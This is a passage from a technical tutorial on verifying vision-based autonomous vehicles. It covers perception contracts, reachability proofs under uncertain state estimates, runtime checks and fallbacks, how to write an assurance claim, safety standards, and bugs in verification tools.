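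The algorithm was applied to an aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2,300 metres from the touchdown point at 10 metres per second. One set of images came from a simulator with varying light and sun angle, and the other came from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare with varying light and snow. For both, the algorithm found a contract and a set of acceptable conditions. These sets of conditions had irregular shapes, so separate limits on each factor would not describe them well.

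The result concerns asymptotic stability, meaning that the aircraft eventually gets close to its reference path, though possibly too late for a landing. The target is a position error below 3.6 metres, and the proof uses a function V that equals half the squared position error when the heading is correct. Outside the target, the proof requires V to fall by at least 0.001 per second. An aircraft 3.7 metres off its path with the correct heading has V = 6.845 and needs to reach 6.48. At that rate, this takes up to 365 seconds, but the approach lasts only about 230 seconds. The aircraft probably converges much faster, but the published condition doesn't guarantee it. The motion model also omits wind.

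The conformance part is statistical. The published formula requires about 34,500 samples to estimate, to within one percentage point and with 99.9% confidence, the fraction of images that meet the contract. Because the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples, the engineer should test the contract on a fresh batch of images, as with a fitted discrepancy bound.

Even if the 99% figure is correct, it applies to images, not landings. At ten images per second, an approach has 2,300 images, so the remaining 1% is 23 images per approach.

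*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) bounds the images that a set of states can produce and computes reachable sets from those bounds, so it doesn't need a separate bound on the estimated position. The method requires a sound description of how the view changes with the state, which is easier to get for a simple scene than for a street.

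### Proving safety when the state is uncertain

Given an error bound, a proof can treat the error as an opponent that always chooses the worst permitted value. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, combine the controller, the sensor and the state estimator into one system whose only inputs are errors e and disturbances d. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the failure region, negative inside it. Their method computes

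V(x₀) = the minimum of l(x(t)) over all times up to the horizon and all permitted e and d.

If V(x₀) is positive, no permitted error can cause a failure from x₀.

Lin and colleagues tested this on an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a wing camera. They measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and set the error bound to include a chosen fraction of them. When it started on the centreline, the aircraft was safe with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7%, the original controller was no longer safe, but they found other controller settings that were.

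At ten images per second, a 20-second run has 200 images. If the remaining 0.32% of errors occurred independently, about 47% of runs would contain at least one error outside the bound. The proof doesn't cover those runs, though most would probably be harmless, because the proof allows for the worst error within the bound at every instant and a single bad image rarely does much. Errors in real images also tend to persist, since the same shadow may cause errors for several seconds.

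A second test used a rover that navigates in the dark, with position errors that grow by 0.1 metres per second. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 random error sequences from each starting state on a grid. These simulations missed many starting states that the worst-case analysis identified as unsafe, even though the results had stopped changing after a tenth of the runs. A stable estimate from random errors is therefore poor evidence about the worst case.

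On a simpler rover problem, the set-based tool NNV marked 1.9 to 3.2 times as much of the state space potentially unsafe as the Hamilton-Jacobi method did. Part of the difference arose because NNV put a box around its sets at every step in this comparison. The Hamilton-Jacobi method computes V on a grid, so without a bound on the grid's numerical error, its answer is a close approximation and not a strict enclosure. Both test systems had one vehicle and three state variables. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, so this version cannot handle groups of vehicles.

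### Repeating the checks during operation

Brakes can wear and fog can thicken after the proof is finished, so the system can keep testing the proof's assumptions while it runs. It can check that its own motion stays inside the predicted sets, that its neighbours behave within their assumed limits, and that the light and weather match the perception contract. It can also compute new reachable sets for the next few seconds from its current position. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that real-time verification needs a simple model, which usually means wider disturbance bounds.

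A failed check is useful only if the system has a safe fallback, such as braking to a stop, and still has time to use it. At 8 m/s, with braking as weak as 3.67 m/s², the car in the example needs 12.7 metres to stop. It must also keep a 1-metre gap, and at ten checks per second it travels 0.8 metres between checks. The fallback therefore has to start while the gap is still at least 14.6 metres.

Lin and colleagues' rover can fall back on its headlights, which reset the position error to zero but use a lot of energy. They used the worst-case analysis to calculate how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and the rover switches on the lights when that time runs out. In their simulations, the rover stayed safe even when it started from points that had led to collisions without lights.

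The fallback must also work when the system has only an estimate of its position. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives conditions under which a controller that uses only an estimated state still keeps the true state safe.

A contract can also correct a sensor reading during operation. If a camera's distance estimates are accurate to within 1 metre, a reading of 12 metres means the true gap is between 11 and 13 metres, and a cautious controller acts as if it were 11. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024) learn such ranges from data, so that each contains the true value with high probability.

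Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied the same idea to adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator, with different roads and weather. In 45 scenarios where the uncorrected system broke a safety requirement, acting on the riskiest state in the range prevented the violation in 33 (73%) and lengthened the journeys by 2.8% on average. They attribute the 12 failures to ranges that did not contain the true state. The correction was therefore only as reliable as the conformance of the learned contract, which the car cannot check directly because the true state is unknown on the road.

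A contract learned in one environment may not hold in another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining a probability from the verified model with a test of how well that model fits the environment where the system operates. Its examples are small: a synthetic perception model and a standard problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley.

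With several agents, one vehicle's fallback can invalidate another's proof. The platoon contract, for example, doesn't cover an emergency stop by the vehicle ahead, so the engineer has to include every fallback manoeuvre in the assumptions of the neighbouring vehicles' proofs.

### Writing the claim

A weak statement of the result for the stopping car would be: "Formal verification shows that the car stops safely behind other vehicles." It is hard to disprove and gives the reader nothing to check. An adequate statement of the same result, with invented version numbers and search effort, looks like this:

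| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The car stops at least 1 metre behind the car ahead |
| Model version | Braking model 2.1, with a fixed delay of 0.5 s |
| Starting set | Speed v from 8 to 10.1875 m/s, gap exactly 2v metres |
| Horizon | 4 seconds |
| Disturbance bounds | Constant deceleration between 3.67 and 4.10 m/s² |
| Other agents | The car ahead stays still and nothing enters the gap |
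| Tool and guarantee | Box-based reachability tool, version 1.4; sound for the model |
| Undecided region | 10.1875 to 10.3125 m/s |
| Known violations | From 10.3125 m/s upwards, with the weakest permitted braking |
| Search effort | 3,000 random simulations of the starting set, no violation |
| Evidence for the bounds | Four dry stops from 10 m/s; at least 60% expected coverage of similar stops |

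The last row shows that the evidence for the bounds is the weakest part of the claim, so more test drives would help more than a tighter proof. A colleague can also use the table to see what to redo after a change. New brake pads require new recordings and a new proof, while a longer starting gap requires only a new proof.

Li and colleagues report a running time of 90 seconds for Verse's seven-car scenario. This figure measures the tool's speed and does not by itself support an assurance claim about seven real cars. To make such a claim, an engineer would also have to state the starting set, the horizon, the sensor error and how the tool obtained its discrepancy bounds.

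Each percentage in a claim needs a unit, because a coverage of 95% of runs can't be combined with one of 99.68% of images until both use the same unit. If the vehicle model misses at most 5% of runs and the perception contract fails in at most 1% of runs, at least 94% of runs meet both assumptions. Multiplying the two coverages would give 94.05%, but only if the failures were independent, and rain affects both brakes and cameras.

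### What standards ask of proofs and simulations

In 2011, RTCA published DO-333, a supplement to its airborne software standard DO-178C that lets developers use formal analysis, including proofs, for some verification objectives that would otherwise require testing or review. The developer has to justify that the method is sound and that the assumptions are valid. The supplement deals with software, so it doesn't settle whether a model of an aircraft's motion is accurate.

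The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, lists formal verification among its methods for checking software units but does not require it. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. A reachability proof and a simulation campaign can both serve as evidence, but the developer still has to explain why the models they use are adequate.

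In 2024, the European regulator EASA published a concept paper on machine learning in aviation, and the American FAA published a roadmap on the same subject. Neither is a binding regulation. Because such documents change, anyone who bases a claim on one should name the edition.

### Faults in the tools

A verification tool is a large program and can contain bugs. A parser may misread a guard, rounding may shrink a set that it should enlarge, or a user may switch on an option that gives up soundness for speed. ISO 26262 requires developers to consider whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely they are to notice.

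An engineer can check a counterexample by replaying it in a different simulator, but a "safe" verdict doesn't come with a run to replay. Some methods produce a certificate, such as a barrier function, that a smaller program can check. Theorem provers like KeYmaera X pass every proof step through a small core, so a bug elsewhere in the program can't make a false proof look valid.

If a tool only computes reachable sets, the engineer can compare its verdict with a second tool's. The two should share as little code as possible. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, for example, NNV relied on CORA for the vehicle's motion, so a fault in CORA could affect both tools in the same way. Two tools may also agree because both received the same wrong model.

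Repeatability packages let other people rerun an analysis. *ARCH-COMP25 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Ladner, 2025) describes how, in the ARCH competition, each team submits its scripts and a Dockerfile, which is a file of instructions for installing the tool and everything it depends on. The organisers run all the tools on the same hardware and archive the submissions and results. An engineer can package an assurance claim in the same way, adding the model, the tool settings, the random seeds and the recorded test drives. Rerunning the package will expose a missing file or a result that depends on one person's computer, but it won't expose a bug in the tool that produces the same wrong verdict every time.
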